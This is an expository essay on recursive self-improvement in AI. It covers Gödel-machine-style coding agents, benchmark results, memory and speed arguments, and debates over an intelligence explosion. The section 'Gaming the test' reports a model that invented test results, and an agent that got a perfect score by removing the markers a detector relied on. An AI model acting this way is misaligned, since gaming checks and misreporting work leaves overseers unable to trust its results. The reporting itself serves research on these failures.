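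The system began with one simple agent, which could run commands and edit files, and kept an archive of its descendants. Each round had five steps:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few working offspring.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and suggests one general improvement.
3. The parent makes that change to its own code, which produces a child.
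4. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code. The most promising agents attempt up to 200.
5. The archive keeps every child that can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

For step 1, each agent's weight is 1/(1 + *e*^(−10(*α* − 0.5))) divided by one more than its number of working offspring, where *α* is the agent's score. An agent with a score of 50% and no offspring has a weight of 0.5, about ten times that of a childless agent at 20%. After nine working offspring, its weight falls to 0.05, about the same as the weaker agent's. The system therefore keeps returning to agents that look unpromising. Two of the best agent's ancestors had scored lower than their own parents.

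After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks in a subset of SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source software projects, up from 20.0% for the first agent. On the full Polyglot benchmark, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The useful changes were ones a human engineer might make, such as replacing a few lines instead of overwriting whole files, and making several attempts at a task before choosing the best.

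Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran versions with one component removed. The Polyglot scores here are for a subset of 50 tasks.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| First agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always continues from the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always continues from the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

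When the first agent made all the changes, about 60% of the gain on each benchmark remained, so improved agents accounted for at most the other 40%. Without the archive, self-modification achieved almost nothing. A bad change made the next improvement harder, because the system had no earlier version to return to.

The controls are informative, but each cost about $10,000 to run on SWE-bench, compared with about $22,000 for the full system, even though all ran for the same number of rounds. On Polyglot, three runs of the full system averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its lead there is unlikely to be due to chance. When the first agent made all the changes, scores rose early but soon levelled off.

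The improvements also helped some models far more than others. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which played no part in the search, the evolved code raised the SWE-bench score from 19.0% to 59.5%. But on Polyglot, code evolved with OpenAI's o3-mini raised the same Claude model's score only from 35.6% to 36.8%. Some of the changes probably made up for weaknesses of o3-mini that Claude did not share.

### Larger gains and new ceilings

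An agent's own score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine, by Wang and colleagues, picks parents by the combined record of an agent and all its descendants (*Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, 2026). Suppose agent A solves 12 of 20 tasks and its descendants solve 20 of 80, while agent B solves 8 of 20 and its descendants solve 48 of 80. The system favours B as a parent despite its lower score, because B and its descendants have solved 56 of 100 tasks, while A and its descendants have solved only 32. Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, perfect knowledge of this combined record would be enough to imitate a Gödel machine.

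*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that gives an agent better evidence before it edits itself. Earlier systems showed the agent a single failure, whereas this method lets it compare failures to narrow down the cause. Suppose one failed task depends on five features of the agent's code and another depends on only two of those five. If both failures have the same cause, the agent has only two features to examine. It can also compare its failed attempt with a successful one by an agent from another branch of the family. With an unchanged open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the method raised the Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.3%.

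Scores from different systems are hard to compare because both the models and the tasks vary. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) gives 56.7% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine and 78.3% for the Mendel Gödel Machine on a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks, but the two systems used different models. The share of its initial failures that each system eliminated is a more useful measure. Apart from the Mendel result, the before-and-after scores below come from the survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) and are for SWE-bench or subsets of it.

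| System | What it changes | Before | After | Share of failures eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | Its own code | 17.0% | 53.0% | 43% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own code | 20.0% | 50.0% | 38% |
| HarnessFix | The code around the model | 45.3% | 57.3% | 22% |
| MemCoder | Its memory | 68.4% | 77.8% | 30% |
| Live-SWE-agent | Its tools, during the task | 70.6% | 75.4% | 16% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine (Polyglot) | Its own code | 50.8% | 93.3% | 86% |

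On SWE-bench, the systems that started with low scores eliminated a larger share of their failures. This may be because simple starting agents had many obvious faults, but the systems differ in too many ways to be sure. The Mendel result shows that much larger gains are possible from a better starting point, at least on Polyglot.

The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change the procedure that suggested improvements. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made this procedure part of the code that an agent may edit. They tested the system on judging whether a conference had accepted a research paper and on designing rewards to train a simulated robot. The score for judging papers rose from 0 to 0.71, and the score for robot rewards rose from 0.06 to 0.37. With the original procedure, the scores were only 0 and 0.21.

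The zeros make the gain on paper reviewing look larger than it was. The first agent scored 0 because it gave its answers in the wrong format, and most runs of the control evidently never fixed this. A coin toss would score about 0.5, and a reviewing agent designed by people scored 0.63.

The experiment's most important test applied the evolved improvement procedure to a new subject, grading mathematical proofs. In 50 rounds, it raised a new agent's score by 0.62, while the original procedure typically produced no gain. The system had therefore become better at making improvements, and the skill carried over to another subject. But when both versions could keep improving their own procedures for 200 rounds, the one with the head start improved sooner but reached 0.64 compared with 0.61 for the other, a difference that chance could explain. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues state that their results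 do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

### Gaming the test

A system that judges changes by their scores will also adopt changes that raise the score without improving anything else. This happened when Zhang, Hu and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to stop a language model from reporting tests it hadn't run. In long sessions, the model sometimes wrote that it had run a test and invented the results. The researchers' code added special markers to the record whenever the agent really used a tool. If these markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating tool use, and the agent lost points.

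One agent got a perfect score after only two modifications, but the fault remained. The agent had disobeyed its instructions and removed the markers that the detector looked for. Another agent reduced the fault without cheating and scored 1.67 out of 2. The researchers had hidden the scoring code from these agents, and they found that such cheating was more common when agents could see the code.

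A language model used as a judge can be lenient in ways that a search exploits. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) studied agents that write research papers for AI reviewers. A writing agent produced by a search with a fixed judge got 64% of its papers past one reviewer, but only 1% to 12% past each of three others. The lenient reviewer accepted AI-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human-written ones.

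Their system lets the judge improve along with the agents. The search runs in stages, and one judge scores all the work within a stage. During each stage, the system also develops rival judges and tests them on work that people or automatic tests have already graded. At the end of the stage, the best judge takes over, and the system deletes every score that depended on the old one. In later stages, judges also score higher for rejecting AI-written papers that the old judge had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted papers by people and by AI at similar rates.

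The method also helped with programming, where automatic tests provide a reliable judge. On the DeepSWE benchmark, an agent developed with an evolving code reviewer passed 82.1% of the held-out tasks, and one from the fixed-judge search passed 75.0%. The fixed-judge search had stopped finding better agents, while the other was still improving. The lead may amount to only a few tasks, since both scores are whole multiples of 1/28, which suggests a small test set. On Polyglot the scores were closer, at 71.7% and 69.9%. The unmodified model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 83.0% on DeepSWE at high reasoning effort, while the evolved agent used low effort, so extra thinking time helped about as much as the whole search.

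### Changing the judge

All these systems use something fixed to decide which changes count as improvements. A Gödel machine judges its first rewrite by the axioms and utility function its designers gave it. The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors rely on benchmarks, and agents in *Hyperagents* cannot change how the system scores them. The Red Queen system replaces its judges but uses fixed examples to choose between them.

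A fixed benchmark limits how far a system can improve. It cannot measure skills it does not test, and it can show less and less improvement as scores approach 100%. An agent that already solves 93.3% of Polyglot has only one task in fifteen left to solve. Someone then has to supply harder tasks, or the system has to find a trustworthy way to create its own.

Perrier considers what would happen if a system could also change how it judges its own progress. Suppose the chess program measures progress by its results against strong opponents, then rewrites this measure to count how rarely it blunders. It might now play more timidly, blunder less and lose more games, which would be an improvement by the new measure but a decline by the old one. The program can't use its current measure to decide whether it has really improved, because the rewrite changed that measure.

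According to Perrier, a system that modifies itself must therefore either keep whatever judges its changes out of its own reach, and so not fully direct its own modification, or include the judge in what it modifies. In the second case, nothing inside the system guarantees that "better", or even "the same system", will keep its meaning. If two copies rewrite themselves differently, both may qualify as the original's successor, and only an outside rule can decide between them. Perrier compares this to the liar paradox, "this sentence is false", in which the sentence is also the thing it refers to.

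This does not mean that a system with a changeable judge will get worse. Perrier requires only that some part of the system stay fixed during a change. The Red Queen system meets this condition by freezing its judge during each stage, and it benefited from changing judges between stages. But it still needed human grades or automatic tests to tell a better judge from a more lenient one. A system that set its own standards with no such check could report improvement indefinitely without getting better.

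### Does self-improvement need a self-model?

A system that judges rewrites by proof needs a description of its own software. A Gödel machine, for example, has to compare a rewrite with its existing software, and it can prove nothing about software that its axioms do not describe.

One argument extends this to self-improving systems in general. A system that can change itself extensively needs a concept of itself to determine which parts it may alter and which goals it must preserve. On this view, its eventual abilities and behaviour would depend more on that concept than on its present intelligence. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) therefore proposes giving agents a self-model that covers their identity, goals, authority, history and social role, and the predicted effects of improving themselves. The argument gives a reason to include a self-model,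 especially for safety, but it does not show that systems cannot improve without one.

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* conjectures that lasting self-modification requires an adequate self-description. Zhang and colleagues base this on von Neumann's idea that machines below a certain level of complexity can build only machines simpler than themselves, while those above it can build more complex ones. They suggest that introspection marks a similar threshold for language models, below which self-improvement would remain partial, depend on outside help or decline. As evidence, they point out that current systems level off and rely on external benchmarks.

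Limited benchmarks could also explain the levelling off, as could the models' inability to change their weights. Zhang and colleagues themselves give another explanation, which is that models trained on the output of earlier models can gradually lose the variety of the original data, and they note that this would affect even a system with a perfect self-model.

There is a strong case that a system can be improved without a self-model. Natural selection produced the human brain by keeping whatever variations worked, without a model of anything. Engineers improve AI systems without modelling themselves, and an AI system could improve other AI systems in the same way. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a separate model diagnosed the agents' faults. In a version where the first agent made all the changes, it mostly edited other agents' code, and the score on SWE-bench still rose from 20% to 39%.

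The remaining 11 points do not show the value of self-awareness either, because the comparison does not separate two advantages of the full system. The agent that made a change was editing its own code, and it was also usually a better programmer than the first agent. Zhang, Hu and colleagues attribute the benefit to programming skill, since an agent better at editing code in general should be better at editing its own.

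The best evidence for self-models comes from *Hyperagents*. Without being told to, the evolved agents wrote code to record how each version had performed and stored notes on what had gone wrong. One agent noted that a recent change had "over-corrected" the reviewer, which now accepted 94% of papers, and the next version tightened the criteria for rejection. These records guided behaviour and are a self-model in the functional sense. They were part of the improvement procedure that worked so well on the new subject, but the researchers did not test the procedure without them, so it is unknown how much they contributed. The records also required no introspection. Like the chess program's file of past games, they were of a kind that any outsider could keep.

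A direct test would compare two copies of an evolved agent. One would edit its own code, and the other would edit the code of an unrelated agent with the same score. Both would have the same records and computing time. If they made equal progress, the skill that matters would be designing agents in general, which is all that Good's original argument requires.

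## What machine memory and speed add

According to the self-awareness argument, people stop after a few passes of self-analysis because they remember too little and think too slowly. Machines can remember so much more and think so much faster that a singularity can seem to follow. The evidence on memory comes from current AI agents, which keep records of their own work, and the case for speed rests on a well-known calculation.

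### Four items and a million tokens

People can hold only a few things in mind at once. The psychologist George Miller estimated the limit at about seven in 1956, and Nelson Cowan lowered the estimate to about four in 2001. Longer-term recall is slow and loses detail, and people often fill the gaps with plausible inventions. People also consciously follow roughly one line of thought at a time, so a chess player absorbed in a position can't study her own thinking at the same moment.

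A language model's nearest equivalent to working memory is its context window. Anthropic lists a window of one million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, or roughly 750,000 words, which would take 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. But a model may not be able to use all the text in its window. *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (He, 2026) describes "context rot", in which recall gets worse as the window fills. Newer models have largely overcome this in tests of simple recall. In one OpenAI test, the model has to find a particular one of eight similar items hidden in a long text. The software developer Simon Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on texts of up to a million.

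Comparing four items with a million tokens exaggerates the difference, because a token is a fragment of text, while an item can be anything a person already knows as a unit. A chess master, for example, remembers a familiar cluster of pieces as one item.

A small memory may even be an advantage. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) discusses N. Lawrence's argument that slow communication forces people to form deep models and abstractions, which a machine that exchanges data quickly may never need. The chess program, for example, would have less reason to look for a rule about time trouble if it could reread all thousand games before each move. Training on human writing does seem to give models many human abstractions, but Genewein and colleagues are unsure whether that is enough.

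People can also keep records on paper and computers. A player who keeps all her games in a database has a near-perfect record of her moves, and she can review them repeatedly even with a working memory of four items. But she has no record of the brain activity that produced the moves, and she can't edit that activity. Those limits probably hold back human self-analysis more than forgetting does.

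### What a complete record makes possible

A computer can copy a program together with its memory, stop it, and later resume it from exactly the same state. A program can therefore experiment on itself in a way that no person can. Suppose the chess program restores its state just before each of 100 past blunders and chooses the move again, once with ten extra seconds and once with a new rule for examining captures. If the extra time prevents 80 of the blunders and the new rule prevents 15, shortage of time was the main cause. A human player can only guess from memory why she blundered, because she cannot return to the state of mind in which she chose the move.

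The program can also test its current version against every earlier one and go back if a change makes it worse. The Darwin Gödel Machine made almost no progress without its archive of old versions. Genewein and colleagues point out that identical copies can share what they learn by pooling the adjustments to their weights, whereas people have to put a lesson into words, which the listener may misunderstand.

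Even with a complete record, a machine still has to find the relevant entry, a difficulty that Good recognized in the 1960s. A recall test specifies what to look for, but a system that studies its own failures has to work out which of a million logged decisions matter and whether two failures months apart have the same cause.

Long jobs also exceed the context window. Earlier models handled this through "compaction", which replaces the older part of a session with a summary and loses detail much as human memory does. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement describes a new way for Codex, the company's coding agent, to preserve earlier context and retrieve it when the window fills.

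### Learning something permanently

A record does not change the system that keeps it. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) makes the distinction precise by dividing a learner into its weights *θ* and whatever it stores outside them, *s*, such as notes and reusable skills. Experience *e* then changes one or both through an update rule *U*:

(*θ*ₙ₊₁, *s*ₙ₊₁) = *U*ₙ(*θ*ₙ, *s*ₙ, *e*ₙ)

Continual learning means improving in this way over a long series of tasks without losing useful earlier abilities. Changing the weights, *θ*, risks that loss. Researchers found in 1989 that training a neural network on new material could overwrite what it had learned before. Many current agents therefore leave *θ* unchanged and update only *s*. A lesson in *s* helps only when the agent loads the right note into its context window, so an agent may repeat a mistake it has already written down.

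Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, measured how much such a memory helps AI agents do research. They gave five agents series of related machine-learning problems, with 30 minutes for each. One copy of each agent kept its conversation, files and code from one problem to the next, while another started every problem afresh. A quarter of the way through the time limit, the copies with a memory led by an average of 24.0 points on a 100-point scale. At the deadline their average lead was 1.2 points, and only two of the five copies with a memory were still ahead.

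Most of the early lead may have come from starting faster. The researchers' efficiency measure averages the best score so far over the whole half-hour, counting it as zero until the agent has a valid solution. Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, gained 21.3 points on this measure and reached its first valid solution 9.2 minutes sooner. Reaching a 70-point solution 9.2 minutes sooner would by itself add about 21 points. GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-5.4 gained only 6.1 and 3.0 points, while repeated runs of GPT-5.6-Sol differed by up to 7.1 points.

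Qin and colleagues also gave agents relevant notes written by agents, notes shuffled between problems, or no notes. The relevant notes changed where the agents began and how they searched, but did not consistently improve the final result. Half an hour may be enough to achieve most of what is possible on such small problems, so the experiment may have missed a benefit that appears only on harder ones. Its results show that memory saves agents from repeating work, but give little sign that memory leads them to better ideas.

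*Continual Learning Exam* uses longer and more varied work. It contains 120 professional tasks, each made up of five assignments, and an agent has to pass each assignment to reach the next. Later assignments draw on information from earlier ones, such as a user's preferences or the correct way to use a tool. The best of 17 combinations of model and agent software, Claude Code running Opus 5, passed 47.7% of all assignments and completed 23.3% of the tasks, even with feedback and a second try after a failed attempt.

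These scores understate how often the agent passes the assignments it reaches, because one failure blocks the rest of a ladder. An agent with a constant 75% chance of passing each assignment it reached would finish about 24% of the ladders and pass about 46% of the assignments, which is close to the real result. A constant chance could mean that the agent learns nothing or that it learns just enough to keep up as the assignments get harder, and the scores are not enough to tell which.

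*Continual Learning Exam* distinguishes gathering knowledge about tasks from improving the rule *U* by which a system learns, and counts only the second as recursive self-improvement. In products such as Codex, people still design most of that rule, although agents have some freedom to choose what to remember. These agents can analyse themselves many times without getting better at self-analysis.

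### Solomonoff's speed explosion

The classic argument about speed goes back to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), he observed that the work of human computer scientists halved the cost of computing about every four years. He reasoned that if machines of equal ability doubled the size of that community, the cost would halve every two years.

He expressed the feedback in two equations. Let *c* be the size of the whole community, with the human part counting as 1, and *x* the computing power that a dollar buys:

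d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*

Here *R* is the yearly spending on machine researchers, and *A* is a constant that makes costs halve every four years when *c* is 1. More researchers make computing cheaper, so the same spending buys still more researchers. For any positive *R*, the community becomes infinite at a finite date. When *R* = 1, a year's spending at the starting price would buy machines equal to the whole human community, and the community becomes infinite after 4.6 years. With a tenth of that spending it takes 11.1 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.5, so a hundredfold cut in spending makes the wait less than five times as long.

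Solomonoff did not take the infinity literally because, he wrote, such a result in science usually means that the equations have stopped being valid. He thought the critical assumption was that costs would keep falling exponentially. This had so far required radically new technologies, such as the transistor and the integrated circuit. For undiscovered technologies, he said, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past". He still thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold.

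His machines add more researchers, each as good as a human one. The better-known version makes the researchers themselves faster. People often credit it to Solomonoff, but the wording that Chalmers quotes comes from a 1996 article by Yudkowsky. Suppose that hardware speed doubles with every two years of researchers' work, and that the researchers are programs running on that hardware. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so they do the next two years' work in one calendar year, and the two years' work after that in six months:

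2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

After *n* doublings, 4/2ⁿ years remain. After ten, the researchers are 1,024 times as fast and have about a day and a half left. After twenty, they are about a million times as fast and have two minutes left. The next doubling has to take one minute, in which somebody would have to design, manufacture and install a new generation of chips. Chalmers notes that the series cannot continue forever under currently accepted physics, and that Yudkowsky himself no longer endorses the argument from hardware trends.

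### Would a fast dog reach human insight?

Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as logically independent, so that either could explode without the other. Vinge asked about a dog's mind running very fast for a thousand years of dog life to test whether speed can substitute for intelligence. He did think that speed alone could achieve a lot. He argued that a prisoner who thought a million times faster than his jailers would probably find a way to escape within a few years of his own time, or a couple of minutes of theirs. But because the prisoner already has a human mind, this example doesn't show that speed can substitute for intelligence.

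Whether speed can replace intelligence depends on the problem. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, gives the example of noughts and crosses, where a player who knows the perfect strategy won't win more games by thinking faster. A chess program keeps benefiting from speed because no real computer could search the game to the end. Hutter points out that in realistic learning problems, many AI methods level off short of the best solution however much computing power they get. He also observes that people are more intelligent than dogs without being faster.

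Even with more time, the dog can't write anything down, so it can't build on what it worked out a century earlier. Human brains have changed little in the last thousand years, yet people have gone from the abacus to the computer by recording what they learned and teaching it. A mind that can do this may gain a great deal from running faster, even if its basic abilities stay the same.

Today's AI systems are far more capable than Vinge's dog in some fields. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI-generated proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. They also argue that millions of human-level systems, each running much faster than a person, would together amount to superintelligence even if none of them became more intelligent. Vinge's objection is more serious for self-analysis, because a system may lack the concepts it needs to understand its own workings.

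### A fast society from inside and outside

Hutter imagines a society of software minds living in a virtual world, run on computers that keep getting faster. If the minds and their surroundings speed up equally, the inhabitants notice no change, except that the physical world seems to slow down when they look out at it. People outside see the society's activity accelerate until they can no longer follow it. For a while they can record events and replay them slowly, but they fall further behind. Eventually the society may look to them like random noise, because perfectly compressed information looks random.

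In Yudkowsky's series, every doubling takes two years of the researchers' own time. They experience steady exponential progress that never ends, while the outside world sees all of it happen within four years.

The acceleration would be real in calendar time, and it could easily count as a "singularity" in the loose sense. But it would not show that the researchers had become better at research. Hutter concludes that an intelligence explosion might even be unobservable, because insiders would not experience one as individuals and outsiders would lose track before they could recognise it.

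Extra computing power could instead run more minds at the original speed. A larger society may produce more inventions each year, but Hutter sees no clear link between how many people take part in a decision and how intelligent the result is.

### The part of the cycle that does not speed up

In Hutter's scenario, the inhabitants' whole environment speeds up with them, but AI researchers made of software would still have to deal with a physical world that runs at its usual speed. If they thought a thousand times faster than humans, a three-month experiment would take 250 years of their time.

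Suppose that developing a new AI system takes 12 months, nine of which go on thinking and three on training and experiments. If only the thinking speeds up, the cycle shrinks as follows:

| Speed of thought | Thinking (months) | Training and experiments (months) | Whole cycle (months) | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human speed | 9 | 3 | 12 | 1 |
| 10 times faster | 0.9 | 3 | 3.9 | 3.1 times |
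| 100 times faster | 0.09 | 3 | 3.09 | 3.9 times |
| 1,000 times faster | 0.009 | 3 | 3.009 | 4.0 times |

At a thousand times human speed, the researchers finish nine months of thinking in under seven hours and then wait three months. Even infinitely fast thought could not cut the cycle to less than a quarter of its original length. In computer engineering, this limit is known as Amdahl's law. If a share *f* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the overall speedup is 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*), which cannot exceed 1/(1 − *f*).

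The limit depends heavily on the made-up split between nine months and three. If thinking took up 99% of the cycle, the limit would be a 100-fold gain. The three months might also shrink. Faster hardware shortens training, and Genewein and colleagues suggest that more capable AI researchers may need fewer experiments because they choose better hypotheses. Cutting the three months to one would raise the overall gain from about fourfold to about twelvefold.

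But the same researchers expect AI development to require ever larger experiments, and they point out that faster thinking cannot speed up chip manufacturing indefinitely. Thinking and experiments may also compete for the same computers. If some part of every round always takes a week, new generations can arrive at most once a week. This makes the infinite series of ever-shorter rounds impossible, although progress could still be extremely fast.

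### More passes or more evidence

Speed helps with any self-analysis that uses only records the system already has. A faster chess program can reread its games, restore old positions and test changes against its earlier versions in proportionally less time, but it can't measure its performance against human grandmasters without waiting for them to move. Likewise, a language model can quickly reread its logs, but somebody has to carry out a changed training run to find out how the change would affect the model.

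The kind of analysis that speeds up most is therefore also the first to stop finding new flaws, since repeated passes with one method soon find nearly every flaw the method can detect. Running many copies does not remove this limit. A thousand copies can each review a thousandth of the record, but a pass that examines the previous pass cannot start until that one finishes.

A larger memory can let a machine find flaws it would otherwise miss. Suppose a bug makes the chess program lose one game in 10,000. A sample of 1,000 games will probably contain no example, and rereading the sample faster won't change that. A record of a million games should contain about 100. If the program can tell these losses from its others, it can restore the position before each one and test what they have in common.

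## The intelligence explosion argument and its critics

When a machine finds a flaw in itself, a better successor follows only if somebody can design one. The most carefully worked-out argument for an intelligence explosion, which Chalmers published in 2010, depends on this ability to design and has no premise about self-awareness. Chalmers took Good's argument that a machine more intelligent than people would also be better at designing machines, and split it into steps that a critic can reject one at a time.

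### Chalmers's three premises

The argument runs:

1. Before long, there will be human-level AI, at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. Soon after that, there will be AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent person.
3. Soon after that, there will be AI++, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise has the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to build them.

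To support the first premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that a close enough simulation would behave as intelligently as the original. He adds that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, engineers should manage it much faster. In a 2012 reply to his critics, Chalmers gave this second argument a lesser role because intelligence might evolve only very rarely, through extraordinary luck, and any species that had such luck would still see that evolution had produced its intelligence.

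The second premise depends on how people first reach human-level AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but there is no obvious way to improve it to produce geniuses. Copying a brain into software is not clearly extendible either, since beyond a certain point a more exact copy is no more intelligent. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution are probably extendible, because engineers can nearly always improve a program or extend its training. A small extension is enough to get from human level to AI+. Chalmers expects more intelligent systems to then invent new methods.

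The third premise needs a stronger assumption, which he calls the proportionality thesis. According to this thesis, whenever systems become more intelligent, their ability to design other intelligent systems grows in proportion. Suppose the first AI+ is 10% more intelligent than its human creators. If the thesis is true, it can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, that successor can do the same, and the 49th system in the series is over 100 times as intelligent as people. If the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the series can go on forever without producing a system more than about 21% above the human level.

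These percentages require a scale for measuring intelligence, and on a logarithmic scale the first series would be a straight line. Chalmers therefore restates the argument in terms of particular abilities. An ability is self-amplifying if systems with more of it can create systems with proportionately more still. Programming might be such an ability, but chess is not. An explosion in programming ability would matter to the extent that other abilities, such as doing science, rose with it.

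He also sets out what could defeat the argument:

| Obstacle | What would happen | Chalmers's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on intelligence | People are already close to the maximum | Unlikely, as evolution would have had to stop near the limit by chance |
| Failure to take off | People cannot create anything more intelligent than themselves | The case for the first two premises counts against it |
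| Diminishing returns | Each gain in intelligence leads to a smaller one | Perhaps the most serious weakness in the argument's structure |
| Weak correlation | Programming ability soars, but other abilities do not follow | An open question |
| Circumstances | A disaster or a shortage of resources stops the work | Possible |
| Motives | People or AI+ systems choose not to create successors, or stop others from doing so | The most likely defeater |

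Chalmers supports proportionality by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. The difference in their design ability was relatively small, he says, yet it made the difference between a computer and nothing of importance. A teacher in one of his audiences parodied Good's argument: a "superteacher" who could teach better than anyone alive could also train even better teachers, so a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects one, probably because a teacher who is 10% better does not produce pupils who teach 10% better. Chalmers replies that designing AI may differ from teaching in this respect. That is a fair reply, but proportionality then needs evidence specific to AI design, and the single comparison with Turing provides very little.

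### Returns on reinvested thought

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats proportionality as a question about investment, asking how much more a system gains when it uses an improvement in its thinking to improve its thinking further. He illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. A chain reaction dies out if *k*, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces, is below one, and grows if *k* is above one. Fermi's reactor had a *k* of 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until he shut it down 28 minutes later.

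The doubling took two minutes only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged after a delay. The prompt neutrons, which emerged immediately, gave a *k* of 0.9946, too low to keep the reaction growing. If they alone had reached 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of an intelligence explosion would similarly depend on how much improvement each round produces and how soon it arrives. A system that rewrites its own software can use each improvement at once to make the next, whereas one that needs better chips must wait for a factory to make them.

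Yudkowsky describes what different values of *k* would mean for AI. With *k* below one, improvement slows to a stop. If every further gain takes exponentially more work, 1,000 units of work might produce a gain of 3 units, and reinvesting those would raise the total gain only to 3.0013. With *k* slightly above one, AI speeds up economic growth gradually. The world economy already reinvests its discoveries and grows roughly exponentially, and any single AI would be a small part of it. With *k* well above one and quick returns, one system could pull far ahead of everyone else.

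To support the last case, he again contrasts human culture, which leaves brains unchanged, with an AI that could improve its own mind. He also argues that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. This suggests that better brains did not become drastically harder to find, at least up to the human level. It is weaker evidence about minds beyond that level, and about designers that work on themselves, because natural selection did not become a better designer as brains improved.

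### Harder ideas and bottlenecks

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but disputes the claim that their intelligence will then keep growing at an accelerating rate through several orders of magnitude. Rapid growth often stops. World population, for example, rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a model from 1960 predicted that it would become infinite by 2026. There are now about eight billion people, and the United Nations projected in 2019 that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

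Thorstad expects the same of AI mainly because good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs, and by the 2000s to fewer than one. He argues that having AI systems do the research would not remove the difficulty, because it lies in the problem itself.

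The best reply to the objection that ideas get harder to find is that research effort can also grow. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold, but chips kept improving on schedule because the industry put in far more effort. People cannot multiply research effort like that forever, but AI systems might, since each improvement would provide more or better researchers. Growth would then continue if effort rose faster than the problems got harder. Thorstad acknowledges that some models of an explosion already include diminishing returns, so his objection shows that proportionality cannot be assumed, but does not disprove it.

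His argument from bottlenecks is strongest against the fastest scenarios. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, which nobody can build all of in days, and a delay in any one of them can hold up the whole process. But Chalmers allows decades for each step, which is long enough to build many factories.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, yet few would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance. For the two games, however, those gains are measured in Elo points, and each extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so a linear rise in Elo is an exponential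 rise in the odds. It is still fair to ask anyone who predicts exponential growth in intelligence to name the scale and explain why growth on that scale would matter.

He also argues persuasively that the Turing example cannot show that returns stay high for long, because it comes from the very beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful. Using the example this way also confuses intelligence with design ability. Some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer, and his ability to design one suggests that his design ability was far above average.

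Thorstad finds a similar gap in *Superintelligence* (2014) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom calculates how fast an AI's intelligence grows by dividing the effort put into improving it by its "recalcitrance", the effort needed for each further gain. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays the same, growth is only exponential. To get an explosion, Bostrom supposes that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. He bases this on a history in which computing capacity doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort, but the semiconductor figures show that the effort was not constant.

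None of this rules out a smaller but still dramatic acceleration. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to speed up research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. That would count as a singularity in the loose sense, even if no machine surpassed people as far as people surpass mice. Thorstad concedes that diminishing returns may not severely limit research that goes only modestly beyond current knowledge.

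### Intelligence and its setting

François Chollet, creator of the Keras deep learning library, argues in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* that intelligence always belongs to a wider situation, including a body, an environment and a culture, and not to a single system. Children who grow up without human culture, he says, do not develop human intelligence, and a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. He concludes that improving the brain alone would accomplish little.

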